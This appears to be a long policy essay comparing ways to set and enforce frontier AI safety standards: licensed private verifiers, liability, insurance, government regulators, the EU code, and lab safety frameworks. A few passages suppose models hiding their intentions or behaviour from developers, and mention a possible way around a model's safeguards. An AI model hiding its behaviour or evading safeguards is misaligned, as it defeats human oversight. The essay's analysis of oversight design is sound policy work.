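Suppose a developer can choose between two licensed certifiers. The strict one would delay a release, costing the developer $50 million, but would prevent expected losses (the size of each loss multiplied by its probability) of $30 million to the developer and $200 million to other people. The lax one would cause no delay and prevent no losses. Society would benefit from the strict certifier, because a $50 million delay would avoid $230 million in expected losses. But a developer that pays only for its own losses would hire the lax one and come out $20 million ahead, because the delay would cost it $50 million and save it only $30 million.

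Courts could change that choice by making the developer pay for harm to others. If it has to pay a share s of that harm, the strict certifier is worth hiring when:

30 + 200s > 50

| Share of the harm to others that the developer pays | What strictness saves the developer | Left after the $50 million delay | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $30 million | –$20 million | Lax |
| 5% | $40 million | –$10 million | Lax |
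| 10% | $50 million | 0 | Either |
| 50% | $130 million | $80 million | Strict |
| 100% | $230 million | $180 million | Strict |

In this example, the developer would choose the strict certifier if it had to pay for more than a tenth of the harm, because the delay costs little by comparison. If the delay cost $150 million, the developer would have to pay for more than 60% of the harm before it made that choice, although society would still gain from it. Labs that value even a short lead as highly as Mark Zuckerberg does may be closer to the second case.

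The size of the worst disasters also weakens liability. The $200 million could come from a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster that costs other people $200 billion. Even if the law made the developer liable for everything, it might be able to pay only $15 billion before going bankrupt, so its expected liability would be only $15 million. That plus its own $30 million is less than the cost of the delay, so the developer would again choose the lax certifier.

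Ball's liability protection would make the problem worse if both certifiers were licensed. Suppose the harm to others came from customers' misuse and the developer would otherwise be liable for all of it. The developer would want the strict certifier if there were no protection, but with it either certificate would spare the developer the $200 million, and the lax one would do so without the delay. The protection may remove less liability than this example assumes, because it is unsettled how far American courts would make a developer pay for a customer's crime. Ball says his proposal includes safeguards against a race to the bottom, and under it the government should authorise only bodies that demand heightened care. But the government would have to spot a lax certifier, and Ball prefers private bodies partly because he doubts that government can keep up with the technology.

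California's weaker incentive may work better here. A liability shield gives every licensed certificate the same value, however little the certifier checked. Under California's approach, a certificate is only evidence, and the plaintiff can bring an expert to explain how little the certifier checked. A developer that expects to be sued therefore has some reason to pay for a strict certifier.

### Credit ratings before 2008

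Credit rating agencies show what can happen when firms choose and pay their own graders. A borrower pays an agency such as Moody's or Standard & Poor's to rate how likely it is to repay its debt. From 1975 the SEC recognised certain agencies, and financial regulators used their ratings to decide which investments were safe. So borrowers had to buy a rating from one of a few recognised private firms, much as developers would have to buy oversight in Hadfield's scheme.

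Before the 2008 crisis, banks bundled home loans into new securities and needed high ratings to sell them. A bank could show a planned bundle to several rating agencies and hire the ones that offered the best ratings. An analyst at Standard & Poor's wrote to a colleague in 2007 that a deal "could be structured by cows and we would rate it". In 2006 Moody's gave its top rating to about 30 mortgage securities every working day. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the official inquiry into the crash, 83% of the mortgage securities that got the top rating that year were later downgraded.

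More competition seems to have made credit ratings worse. In a 2011 paper, the economists Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn studied corporate bond ratings during the years when Fitch, a third agency, was taking business from the two leaders. They found that as Fitch grew, the leaders' ratings became more generous and got worse at predicting which companies would default. Supporters of IVOs should take this seriously, because it happened even though the agencies had official recognition and long reputations, and everybody could eventually see which companies defaulted.

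But how the agencies were paid doesn't explain the whole failure. Their models badly underestimated the chance that house prices would fall across the country at once, and so did many investors who stood to lose their own money. If the agencies had worked for the investors, they would probably have been more sceptical but might still have been wrong. They did less badly with ordinary corporate bonds, for which they had decades of records and thousands of clients. Mortgage bundles were new, and a few banks brought in much of the business, so an agency could not easily afford to lose one of them.

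Frontier AI looks more like the mortgage business. The product keeps changing, there have been almost no recorded disasters, and an IVO with two frontier labs as clients would lose half its income if one of them left. California's ban on payments that depend on the result wouldn't prevent that loss, because a lab can pay the agreed fee for a harsh report and then hire a different IVO the next year.

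### Taking away the licence

The simplest answer to a lax certifier is to take away its licence. Connecticut's commissioner can do so if a verified model causes the kind of harm the programme was meant to prevent and the harm reveals a serious flaw in the IVO's methods. The commissioner can also act earlier if the verification process is ineffective or misleading. California's agency must write procedures for suspending IVOs, including for conflicts of interest and conduct that casts doubt on their competence.

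When the commissioner has to wait for an accident, the threat works poorly against the most serious disasters. To act earlier, the state must judge whether an IVO's methods are good enough, which is hard for a consumer-protection department if even the labs aren't sure. A federal agency could help by retesting a random sample of certified models with secret tests. It would need much of the technical staff that private regulation was supposed to make unnecessary, though fewer people than it would need to supervise every lab.

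A government may also hesitate to close a large certifier. If one of only three IVOs lost its licence, its clients would need certificates from the other two, which might not have enough staff. In 2002 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed after prosecutors charged it over its work for Enron, and the number of giant accounting firms fell from five to four. Prosecutors have since had reason to be careful with the remaining four. A legislature could make developers more cautious by cancelling the legal protection of every client whose certifier loses its licence, but that would make officials even more reluctant to revoke a licence.

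### Letting the state assign the certifier

The state could prevent developers from choosing a lax certifier by assigning an IVO to each lab by lottery and paying it from a fund to which all labs contribute. Researchers have tested a similar arrangement on factory auditors. In 2010, after the financial crisis, the Senate voted for a similar plan, proposed by Senator Al Franken, in which a board would have assigned a credit rating agency to provide the first rating of each new bundle of loans. The final law replaced the plan with a requirement that the SEC study the question, and the SEC never put the assignments into effect.

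A lottery would also make it easier to learn which standard works. Careful labs would be as likely as careless ones to get the strict certifier, so a difference in results would be better evidence of the standard's effect. With only a handful of labs, however, it would take many years and many models for chance differences between the groups to average out.

An IVO with guaranteed clients, however, has no reason to invent anything. The state could restore some competition by sending more work to the IVOs that do best, but it can't measure which ones do best at preventing rare disasters. Labs would also object, with some justification, if a lottery assigned one of them a standard that cost $50 million to meet and its rival one that cost nothing.

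### Compulsory insurance

The compulsory liability insurance that LawAI prefers would change the developer's choice through the premium. Suppose the policy in the example covers all $230 million of expected losses. An insurer that trusted the strict certifier's methods could charge $230 million less for a developer that used them, and the developer would then accept the $50 million delay. The insurer could also hire the certifier directly, in which case the developer would have no say in who examined it.

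This remedy deals with the right problem, but it depends on three things that frontier AI doesn't yet have.

An insurer needs to know how much a safeguard reduces the expected loss, and it usually learns this from past claims. Frontier AI has produced few claims, and none from a catastrophe. Insurers could start with guesses and correct them, as they have done with other new risks. But they compete for customers, and the one that underestimates the danger most will offer the lowest premium.

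The cover also has to be very large. In the example with a $200 billion disaster, a $15 billion policy would not change the developer's choice, and a $20 billion policy would make it indifferent. American nuclear plants have about $16 billion of liability cover for an accident, including the contributions that every reactor operator would have to make, and the industry and the government took decades to build it up. An insurer that promises more than it can pay can ignore the part of the loss that others would bear, just like a developer that would go bankrupt. The government could cover the largest losses itself, but it would need its own estimate of the danger to decide what to charge for that cover.

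Finally, liability insurance pays only when the developer is liable. If a legislature combined compulsory insurance with Ball's protection, insurers would have no reason to price the risk of misuse by customers, so developers could not learn about that risk from their premiums. Even without the protection, victims of a large cyberattack might be unable to prove which model the attackers had used. A law could make developers pay for certain kinds of harm even if they had not been careless, but somebody would still have to trace the harm to a model.

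Insurance seems the best of the three remedies for medium-sized harms that happen often enough for insurers to price, such as fraud or break-ins by AI agents. For the largest disasters, the premium would still be an expert's guess, but the expert would lose money by guessing too low.

### Whether rival standards would become one

A market in standards may not produce a canonical standard, and Ball doesn't promise that it will. He defends competition between private bodies as a way to test different approaches, and he thinks an altogether different system may be appropriate once the transition to advanced AI is over.

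Several provisions in the new state laws would still make the standards more alike. IVOs in California must send the state a yearly summary of their standards and methods, so rivals can copy what looks good, although the IVOs may redact trade secrets. The state's agency must also identify standards, and an audit under one of them has a defined status in court. If the agency identifies only one or two, most developers will probably want an IVO that uses those. Applicants in Connecticut may describe how their methods align with standards from ISO or the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency. Connecticut's evaluators must also recommend how it and other states could recognise each other's IVOs, which would be easier to justify if the IVOs required similar things.

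IVOs have reasons both to support and to resist a common standard. Developers will ask for one because it would save them from preparing for a different test in each state, but it would also take away one of the main things an IVO has to sell. If the lax certifier in the example won all the clients, the market would quickly settle on a single standard that prevented nothing.

Fathom says Connecticut's approach follows models that have worked in financial auditing and product safety certification. In both fields, private firms compete to do the checking, but they mostly don't compete over what the rules require. The accounting firms that audit American public companies all use the same accounting standards, which a single private board writes and the SEC recognises. Federal regulators recognise private laboratories that test electrical equipment for workplaces. Rival laboratories can test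 a product against the same published standard, so a manufacturer can choose a cheaper or faster one without getting a weaker rule.

These precedents support letting several licensed bodies check the labs. They offer much less support for letting each body write its own standard, except as a temporary way to find out what the common one should contain. A legislature could license several standards for a few years, require the IVOs to publish comparable results, and then have someone choose among the standards. The legislature would have to decide who makes that choice before the IVOs and their clients grew attached to their own versions.

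## The case for government-written standards

If several private standards compete, somebody eventually has to choose among them. Some people would rather have a public body write the standard from the start. They accept that the labs know more about AI, but think writing the rules also requires authority that no private body has.

Supporters of government-written standards begin with who bears the risk. Most of the people an engineered epidemic would kill would never have bought anything from the lab whose model helped make it. They can't avoid the danger by choosing another product, and they have no seat on the lab's board, but they can vote. On this view, the public should decide how much catastrophic risk a lab may impose on strangers, and the lab's technical knowledge doesn't entitle it to make that choice. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Responsible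 Innovation at the Frontier* that labs should contribute what they know, but a federal regulator should write the minimum standard.

Governments have made such choices before. American rules for large aircraft require that any failure that would destroy the plane be "extremely improbable". Guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) defines that as a chance of about one in a billion per flight hour. Officials picked the number, so voters had only indirect influence over it. But a citizen can comment on a draft rule, challenge it in court or ask Congress to overrule it. People outside OpenAI have none of these ways to contest its promise to "sufficiently minimize" risk.

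Supporters also argue that a tax-funded agency is more independent because it doesn't lose a client when it fails a model. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Officials face other pressures. Some hope to work for a lab later, and all answer to elected politicians, who may want their country's labs to beat foreign competitors.

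The most practical argument for government-written standards is that governments can enforce them. Public institutes in the United States and Britain test frontier models because the labs give them access, and a lab can limit how long testers have, as OpenAI did when it gave SecureBio four days with Astra. A law can compel a lab to provide the model, the documents and the time. It can also stop a release, which even Hassabis's industry body could not do without the government.

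### Who decides under Amodei's proposal

In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs, and he wants regulation like the FAA's. An outside party would have to test the strongest models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that poses an unacceptable risk.

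Axios' *Behind the Curtain* describes Amodei's plan as a federal agency that can block a release from the first day, and contrasts it with the plans of two rivals. Hassabis wants an industry-funded body modeled on FINRA, while Sam Altman wants an American-led international forum that certifies countries and companies, like the International Atomic Energy Agency.

But Amodei would accept testing by either a government agency or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. He calls the second option a "regulatory markets" approach, which is Hadfield's term. The private organisations would assess the risk, and the government would keep the power to block.

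The more detailed framework that Anthropic (2026) published alongside the essay gives private evaluators more influence than the comparison with the FAA suggests. Each lab would write its own safety framework, describing how it evaluates the four dangers and which standards it relies on. It would also publish a risk report at least every six months. An independent evaluator would review the report and say whether it agrees with the lab's estimate of the risk.

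Anthropic then lists four violations that would let an agency act:

1. The lab hasn't completed or published the required reports and evaluations.
2. The evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
3. The evaluator had too little time or access.
4. The lab's own assessment or the independent evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with the safeguards in place.

One optional limit on the agency, which Anthropic calls "cabined discretion", would forbid it to act on its own assessment of the risk. Suppose a lab and its evaluator both conclude that a model is safe enough, but the agency's scientists think it is dangerous. If the evaluator was qualified and had enough access, the agency couldn't block the model, so a private body would decide when the government could use its power. Without that limit, the agency could overrule both the lab and the evaluator. Anthropic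 presents the enforcement designs as options and doesn't choose one.

Anthropic's framework also differs from aircraft certification in its timing. A manufacturer can't sell a new type of airliner until the FAA has certified it, but the framework doesn't require an agency to approve each model before release. The agency could fine a lab, stop it from releasing further models until it corrects a violation, or in extreme cases restrict a model already in use. The framework is still much stronger than OpenAI's proposal for a federal law, under which, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* points out, the evaluator can't block a release.

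Amodei's proposal would put government power behind standards that the labs mostly write. One reason may be the old objection, which Amodei concedes, that regulators often lack the information to weigh complicated trade-offs. He writes that a detailed law in 2023 or 2024 would probably have missed the real dangers. Anthropic decided that transparency should come first and in 2025 supported laws such as California's SB 53. Amodei thinks it is now time for binding rules because the dangers have become clear, and his main example is the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview.

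That example shows that a danger exists, but an official can't work out from it how many days of testing are enough or how good a safeguard has to be. The case for giving government the power to stop a model has therefore strengthened faster than the case for having government write the tests.

### What Boeing knew about the 737 MAX

Aircraft certification depends on the manufacturer's knowledge too, even though the government writes the standard. The FAA doesn't have enough engineers to check every part of an airliner, so Congress lets it authorise the manufacturer's employees to do much of the checking on its behalf. When Boeing designed the 737 MAX, about 45 FAA staff oversaw a Boeing unit of roughly 1,500 people who did this work.

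The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled at steep angles. Boeing added software called MCAS that could automatically push the nose down based on a single sensor's reading. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty readings triggered the software on two flights, the pilots failed to regain control, and 346 people died.

The public standard was strict, but it depended on how the manufacturer classified a failure. Guidance on aircraft safety ties the permitted probability to the severity of the result:

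| Severity of the failure | Permitted probability per flight hour | Expected failures in 10 million flight hours |
|---|---|---|
| Major | 1 in 100,000 | 100 |
| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | 1 |
| Catastrophic | 1 in 1 billion | 0.01 |

Boeing classified an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", assuming that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within seconds. If Boeing had classified the failure as "catastrophic", the permitted probability would have been 10,000 times lower, and the rules would not have allowed one faulty sensor to cause it. In a 2012 simulator test, one of Boeing's own pilots took more than ten seconds to respond, which was some evidence against the assumption, but Boeing didn't tell the FAA.

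Boeing also made MCAS more powerful late in the design. The FAA officials who decided what pilots had to learn about the plane didn't know this, and let Boeing leave the software out of the manuals. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived those officials, though a jury later acquitted one of the two. An international panel of regulators found that information about MCAS had reached different parts of the FAA in fragments, so hardly anyone there could see its full effect.

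A frontier lab could make this kind of mistake at least as easily. If a government standard required strict safeguards for models that could cause a catastrophe, the lab would usually be the first to judge whether its model met that description. Anthropic's framework would let an evaluator see the unredacted risk report, use the lab's best models and ask questions. That access helps, but the evaluator still has to know what to ask. FAA staff could have asked Boeing how far MCAS could move the tail, but the few who needed the answer had no reason to think the limit had changed.

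The MAX is a poor argument for leaving standards to manufacturers. Once regulators lost confidence in the plane, they grounded it around the world for 20 months or more, which no private certifier could have done. In 2020 Congress required manufacturers to disclose more about systems like MCAS and gave the FAA more control over the company employees who act on its behalf. American aviation had also become extremely safe under the arrangement that certified the MAX. But the FAA's rules are based on a century of accidents and on parts whose failure rates engineers can measure, whereas no one today could fill in the middle column of the table for an AI model.

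### California's plan for baseline standards

California's administration wants the government to write more of the standard. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom convened four experts to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws. His *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026) justifies the state's role partly by "inaction by Congress". The experts' report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out in November. It recommends that the state, "not companies themselves", set baseline standards that all AI companies must follow, according to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026).

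Licensed independent verification organisations (IVOs) would turn the state's standards into test procedures and assess the large developers continuously, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. They would give the state their unredacted findings. CalMatters adds that the state could revoke an IVO's licence and might assign evaluators to labs itself. Labs would have 48 hours to report a critical incident, instead of the 15 days under current law. The state could also limit the use of AI to design more powerful AI.

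Hadfield was one of the four experts, and the plan comes much closer to her scheme than SB 813 does, since audits under SB 813 are voluntary. Under the plan, the state would set the goal, every large developer would face assessment, and private bodies would work out the method.

How much the state decides would depend on how precisely it writes its standards. Suppose its baseline prohibits a model from giving significant help to someone making a biological weapon. One IVO might put 200 written questions to the model. Another might give trained biologists two weeks in a laboratory with the model's help. A model could easily pass one test and fail the other, so whoever designed the test would decide what "significant help" means. If the state instead specified the test and the highest acceptable score, it would need scientists who could design the test and replace it when it stopped working.

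The report doesn't bind anyone, and the legislature would have to enact its recommendations. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the most ambitious state AI bills have failed, while modest ones that mirror what the industry already does have become law. This is a reason to expect less from government-written standards. A legislature can adopt the labs' existing practice as a public standard. That would make the practice harder for a lab to abandon, but the public would have decided little about how much risk to accept.

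### Whether a government could find the staff

Public institutes have expertise in frontier AI, but on a small scale. The UK AI Security Institute, probably the best-resourced, said in 2025 that it had a budget of about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. In 2024, Congress set aside up to $10 million for the American institute that has since become CAISI. Some of SAFA's planners doubt CAISI's capacity.

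A full regulator would need more people than that. ARI wants resident teams at each lab, like those the Federal Reserve keeps at the largest banks, and separate teams to test the models. Its plan covers five areas of risk. If five labs each had four resident examiners for each area, the government would need 100 examiners in addition to the testing teams. That is a small number for a national government, but hiring them would be hard because labs pay very high salaries. ARI suggests using the special hiring and pay rules of a national laboratory.

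Merlin Stein, Milan Gandhi and colleagues (2024) reached a similar estimate in *Public vs Private Bodies*, which draws on nine auditing regimes in other industries, including nuclear safety and the life sciences. They think a jurisdiction as large as the United States or the EU may need hundreds of public employees to audit advanced AI, and that the number should grow with the risk and with the industry's size and concentration. They also want public bodies to have extensive access to models and facilities.

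Their main recommendation is that public bodies take a direct part in the evaluations that matter most for safety, especially those that require access to a model's inner workings. In these tests, mistakes have severe consequences, the information is sensitive, and a lab's claims are expensive to verify. Private auditors under public oversight could more efficiently review a lab's management and computer security, where other industries have long experience. They could also run tests that need only the model's answers.

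This division would reserve public money for the work that private firms are least able to do credibly. The argument for it relies on comparisons between industries that differ in many ways, so it can't prove that public auditors caused the better results anywhere. But it is consistent with what happened with the 737 MAX, when the FAA delegated a check whose importance it had not understood. An agency that does some of the deepest testing itself is more likely to notice when a lab or a private auditor has left something out.

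Under ARI's proposal, only the government may judge whether a lab's framework is good enough. An outside body may eventually check whether the lab follows it, because that means comparing conduct with a published text. Since ARI sees no healthy market in IVOs today, the government would do both jobs at first. Later, in each area of risk, a lab would face one examination by the government and one by an IVO of the lab's choice. In the last phase, two IVOs would examine the lab, one of them assigned by the government. The government would still do some of the examinations to keep its staff skilled.

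ARI argues that even a government with good enough staff will eventually need private help because of the volume of work. That seems right for the long run, but for the next few years, hiring the first hundred competent people may well be the harder problem.

### The EU's Code of Practice

The European Union used outside experts to help write detailed rules for AI companies. Its AI Act places duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models. Providers of the strongest models must, among other things, assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale harms to the public. The Act leaves the details to a code of practice. The European Commission appointed independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, to lead the drafting, and about a thousand companies, researchers and other participants could comment. The experts published the final text in July 2025, roughly ten months after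 the work began and two months late.

Companies can choose whether to sign the code, but they must meet their duties under the Act either way. A company that follows the code can use it to show compliance. One that hasn't signed must show compliance in some other adequate way, and can expect more questions. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and to order it to restrict or withdraw a model. For a lab with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $600 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in California.

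OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Mistral and Cohere, which complain about rules written by the leading American labs, also signed. They may have had several reasons to sign, but their signatures are some evidence that rivals trust a publicly appointed author more than they trust a competitor.

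The code specifies more than the American laws do. A lab must cover four dangers (chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation), send the Commission a report on each model and, in most cases, bring in outside evaluators. But the experts left the central question, how much risk is acceptable, to the labs. Each lab defines its own risk levels and criteria for acceptable risk, and has to justify them. The Commission can reject a poor justification, so the lab's decision is no longer final, but the code sets no public figure for acceptable risk.

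The formal standards bodies have contributed little for frontier AI. In 2023 the Commission asked the European organisations CEN and CENELEC to write standards for the Act by April 2025. They missed the deadline, and the first draft, on quality management, went out for public comment only in October 2025. The request covered high-risk systems such as hiring software, not general-purpose models, so frontier labs would not have had a standard even if the two bodies had finished on time. If a formal European standard for general-purpose models appears, companies that follow it will be legally presumed to comply with the Act, a benefit the code doesn't provide.

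| Design | Who writes the standard | Who tests the models | Who can stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's framework | Mostly each lab, within limits set by law | The lab and an independent evaluator | An agency or a court, after a listed violation |
| California's report | The state writes the baseline, and IVOs write the tests | Licensed IVOs | The state, subject to court review |
| EU Code of Practice | Independent experts, though each lab sets its own criteria for acceptable risk | The lab, usually with outside evaluators | The European Commission |
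| ARI's blueprint | A federal regulator | The government, later with private verifiers | The government, with prompt court review |

### Keeping public rules up to date

The late European standards illustrate the complaint that public rules become outdated quickly. The code shows that a public process can be much faster if an official body appoints a small group to write the draft and doesn't wait for everyone to agree. Ten months is still a long time in frontier AI, but many of the code's duties, such as testing for named dangers and reporting incidents, should outlast the models they first applied to.

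When an aircraft has an unusual feature that the existing rules don't cover, the FAA can also issue "special conditions" for that design and leave the general rules alone. An AI regulator could do the same for a model with a new ability. That would be quick, but it would give officials a lot of discretion over a single company's product.

ARI proposes to update the minimum standard on a fixed cycle, using the labs' published practices, government analysis and independent research. If a lab showed that a stronger safeguard was feasible, the regulator could require it of every lab in the next cycle. No update could lower the margin of safety. In the invented case of Alder, Birch and Cedar, this rule would have prevented the testing period from shrinking from 30 days to five.

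A standard that can only get stricter can also preserve a mistake. For example, a limit on how often a model is caught cheating might lead labs to train models to hide their intentions, and a later regulator would want to drop the limit. ARI would permit technical changes as long as safety didn't fall, but officials would have to show that models were no less safe without the limit, which could take years of argument with today's measurements. The rule against backsliding works best for requirements like testing time and incident reports, where people can usually tell which of two rules is stricter.

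Knowing that a good safeguard may become compulsory can also discourage labs from trying new ones. Cedar might decline to try an expensive method, in case it works and the regulator requires it everywhere. A lab that is already ahead could have the opposite incentive, since a requirement for everyone would burden its rivals more.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

People who fear that officials will act arbitrarily can point to a recent order. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order applied to foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* reports that Anthropic shut off both models for every customer.

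According to Anthropic, the government was worried about a possible way around the safeguards that limit Fable's use in finding software vulnerabilities. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that Anthropic had no other way to obey, because a cloud service doesn't ask for its users' nationality.

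The government used export law. The Commerce Department sent an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it now needs a licence to export something. Such a letter takes effect at once, without the public comment that a new rule requires. Lawfare considered the legal framework "facially plausible" before Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the letter's two legal citations weak.

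One was a regulation on exports for military intelligence in certain countries, including Russia and China (15 C.F.R. § 744.22). But the order applied to foreigners of every nationality, and the letter didn't specify what military-intelligence use the models had enabled. The other was a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security (50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1)). The statute gives Commerce broader power, but only over exports.

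It is doubtful whether using Fable counts as an export. American law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country. But Fable's users receive only its answers, not the model's weights or code, and the Commerce Department has treated cloud computing as a service that these rules don't cover. The government could reply that foreign labs can extract some of the technology by training their own models on large numbers of answers. Harvard Law Review weakens this reply with a close parallel. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet the rules don't treat giving a foreigner that version as releasing the source code.

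The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June. Commerce lifted the restrictions a week later after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Customers began to regain access on 1 July (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*), after an 18-day suspension.

The government may have had a good reason to worry about Fable, but outsiders couldn't judge because the order was secret and no published standard set out what a model had to do to stay on the market. Some suspected that officials had singled out Anthropic, which the Department of War had labelled a supply chain risk in February. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* argues that without broader safety rules, Commerce may have no option but to issue private orders to one company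 at a time.

The episode therefore supports arguments both for and against a government standard. It confirms that officials will stretch their powers, and a new AI agency would have more power over models than Commerce did. But officials intervened without a standard, and a published one would at least have given Anthropic and the courts rules to hold them to.

The proposals would each have restrained such an order differently. Under Anthropic's proposal, the agency could have issued it only for one of the four listed violations. Under ARI's plan, an emergency order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would have to find substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. California would require compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control, and the order would have to be the least restrictive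 measure that removes the threat. It would take effect immediately, but the lab could ask a court to suspend it.

A narrow way around one model's safeguards would probably not have met ARI's or California's test. But the same protections could fail in a worse case, such as a model that had begun to hide its behaviour from its developer. After 72 hours, officials might have only a few ambiguous logs, and a judge who applied the test honestly might let the model back into use.

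## Whether the labs' own standards are becoming alike

Dean Ball's plan works only if the labs' frameworks converge. The companies that signed the White House accord have promised minimum standards by the end of January 2027. Because the labs publish their frameworks, anyone can check how far these have converged, though the answer depends on what has to match.

Two labs' frameworks may share only their headings, such as dangerous abilities and outside review. They may also share danger levels and the tests that show whether a model has reached one. Or they may lead to the same decisions about which models to hold back, and only those decisions matter to the people a dangerous model could hurt.

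Matching headings are weak evidence that two labs would make the same decisions, because each lab also chooses its own thresholds and who can order a stop. Suppose two of the invented labs, Alder and Birch, have identical tables of contents, including a section called "When we stop development". Alder stops when a model breaks into a test network in one attempt out of ten, and Birch stops at five out of ten. Alder's head of safety can order the stop alone, while Birch's chief executive has to agree. If a model succeeded three times out of ten, Alder would shelve it and Birch would sell it.

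### What twelve frameworks have in common

When METR first compared the frameworks in August 2024, only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published detailed ones. The latest edition, from December 2025, adds Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. METR looks for nine common elements and counts the companies that have each:

| Element | Companies out of 12 |
|---|---|
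| Safeguards for released models | 12 |
| Some form of accountability | 12 |
| A way of updating the framework | 12 |
| Protection of model weights against theft | 11 |
| Danger levels defined by what a model can do | 9 |
| When and how often to test | 9 |
| Conditions for halting a release | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Testing that aims to bring out a model's full abilities | 7 |

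Every company has promised to update its framework, but a third of them have no conditions for halting development. Only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft have all nine elements. Safety frameworks have clearly spread, but many of the newcomers adopted only some of the elements.

METR's count can't show whether two companies that share an element make equally strong promises. METR warns that each policy is distinct and that some differ substantially. Cohere, for example, concentrates on harms such as insecure code and illegal discrimination, while other companies write about weapons that could cause a catastrophe. xAI and Magic rely heavily on benchmark scores, which most of the others don't. The count is also dated, because METR used the version of Anthropic's policy in force in December 2025, which Anthropic replaced 11 weeks later.

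### Similar dangers, different levels

Most of the frameworks cover biological weapons and cyberattacks, and half cover AI that automates AI research. Some of their danger levels for biological weapons are also close. OpenAI rates a model High if it gives someone with a basic technical background meaningful help with a known biological or chemical threat. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026 version) has a threshold for models that significantly help people with almost the same background, such as an undergraduate science degree.

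But labs may use the same word for different levels. Microsoft and OpenAI both have levels called High and Critical. In the text METR quotes, Microsoft rates a model Critical if it makes a known weapon much easier for a low-skilled person to produce. OpenAI reserves Critical for models that help experts create highly dangerous new threats, or that can carry out the whole production process without human intervention. A customer who read that each lab had rated one of its models High could easily assume, wrongly, that the two ratings meant the same thing.

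The gap is wider for automated AI research. Suppose AI has tripled the pace of progress at a lab, although the lab still needs its human researchers. Anthropic would treat its threshold as met, which requires only a doubling that plausibly comes from automation. OpenAI's Critical level requires either a superhuman AI research scientist or a pace, sustained for several months, at which a new generation of models takes a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024. The lab would not reach that level unless it had such a scientist.

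The two companies would also respond differently once they agreed that a model had crossed the line. OpenAI promises to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic's plan, which doesn't include a halt, is to run ambitious security projects, log and analyse all its critical development work, assess its models' alignment and publish the results for outside review.

### What the frameworks leave out

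In *Safety Frameworks and Standards*, Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues (2025) compared the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta with established risk management standards. The standards included ISO 31000, which applies to any organisation, and one for medical devices. The Oxford-led team found that the frameworks increasingly share a high-level structure but often differ in terminology, processes and implementation.

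Under the established standards, an organisation first sets criteria for judging whether a risk is significant, then estimates how severe and how likely the harm is, and treats the risk accordingly. The labs instead mostly use a danger level defined by a model's abilities. They often don't explain why they chose that level, or how a test result translates into the severity and likelihood of harm.

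This omission makes it hard to tell which of two frameworks is stricter. An outsider comparing OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's danger levels for hacking has to compare two written descriptions. If each lab estimated the yearly chance of a disaster from a model that had just reached the lab's danger level, the outsider could compare the two levels directly. The evidence on evaluations suggests the estimates would be rough, but they would still show whether the labs were aiming at similar levels of risk.

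Ziosi and colleagues don't think the labs should simply adopt the older standards, which are abstract and not written for frontier AI. The labs are ahead on incident reporting and testing by outsiders, which general risk standards rarely include, so a merged standard could be better than either. A shared vocabulary would also help auditors, though two labs can use the same definition of risk and accept very different amounts of it.

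### Cyberattacks in three frameworks

The table compares OpenAI's April 2025 framework, version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework (September 2025) and Anthropic's July 2026 policy. Google DeepMind's entry on rivals comes from the February 2025 version of its framework.

| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name of the level | High and Critical | Cyber uplift level 1 | No level for cyberattacks |
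| Trigger | High: automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of valuable flaws. Critical: does the same with unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or invents and carries out new kinds of attack, without human guidance | Gives enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | None |
| Required safeguard | High: strong security, and protection against misuse and misalignment. Critical: a halt until OpenAI has specified stricter safeguards | Security controls, and a written argument that the model is safe before general release | None specific to cyberattacks |
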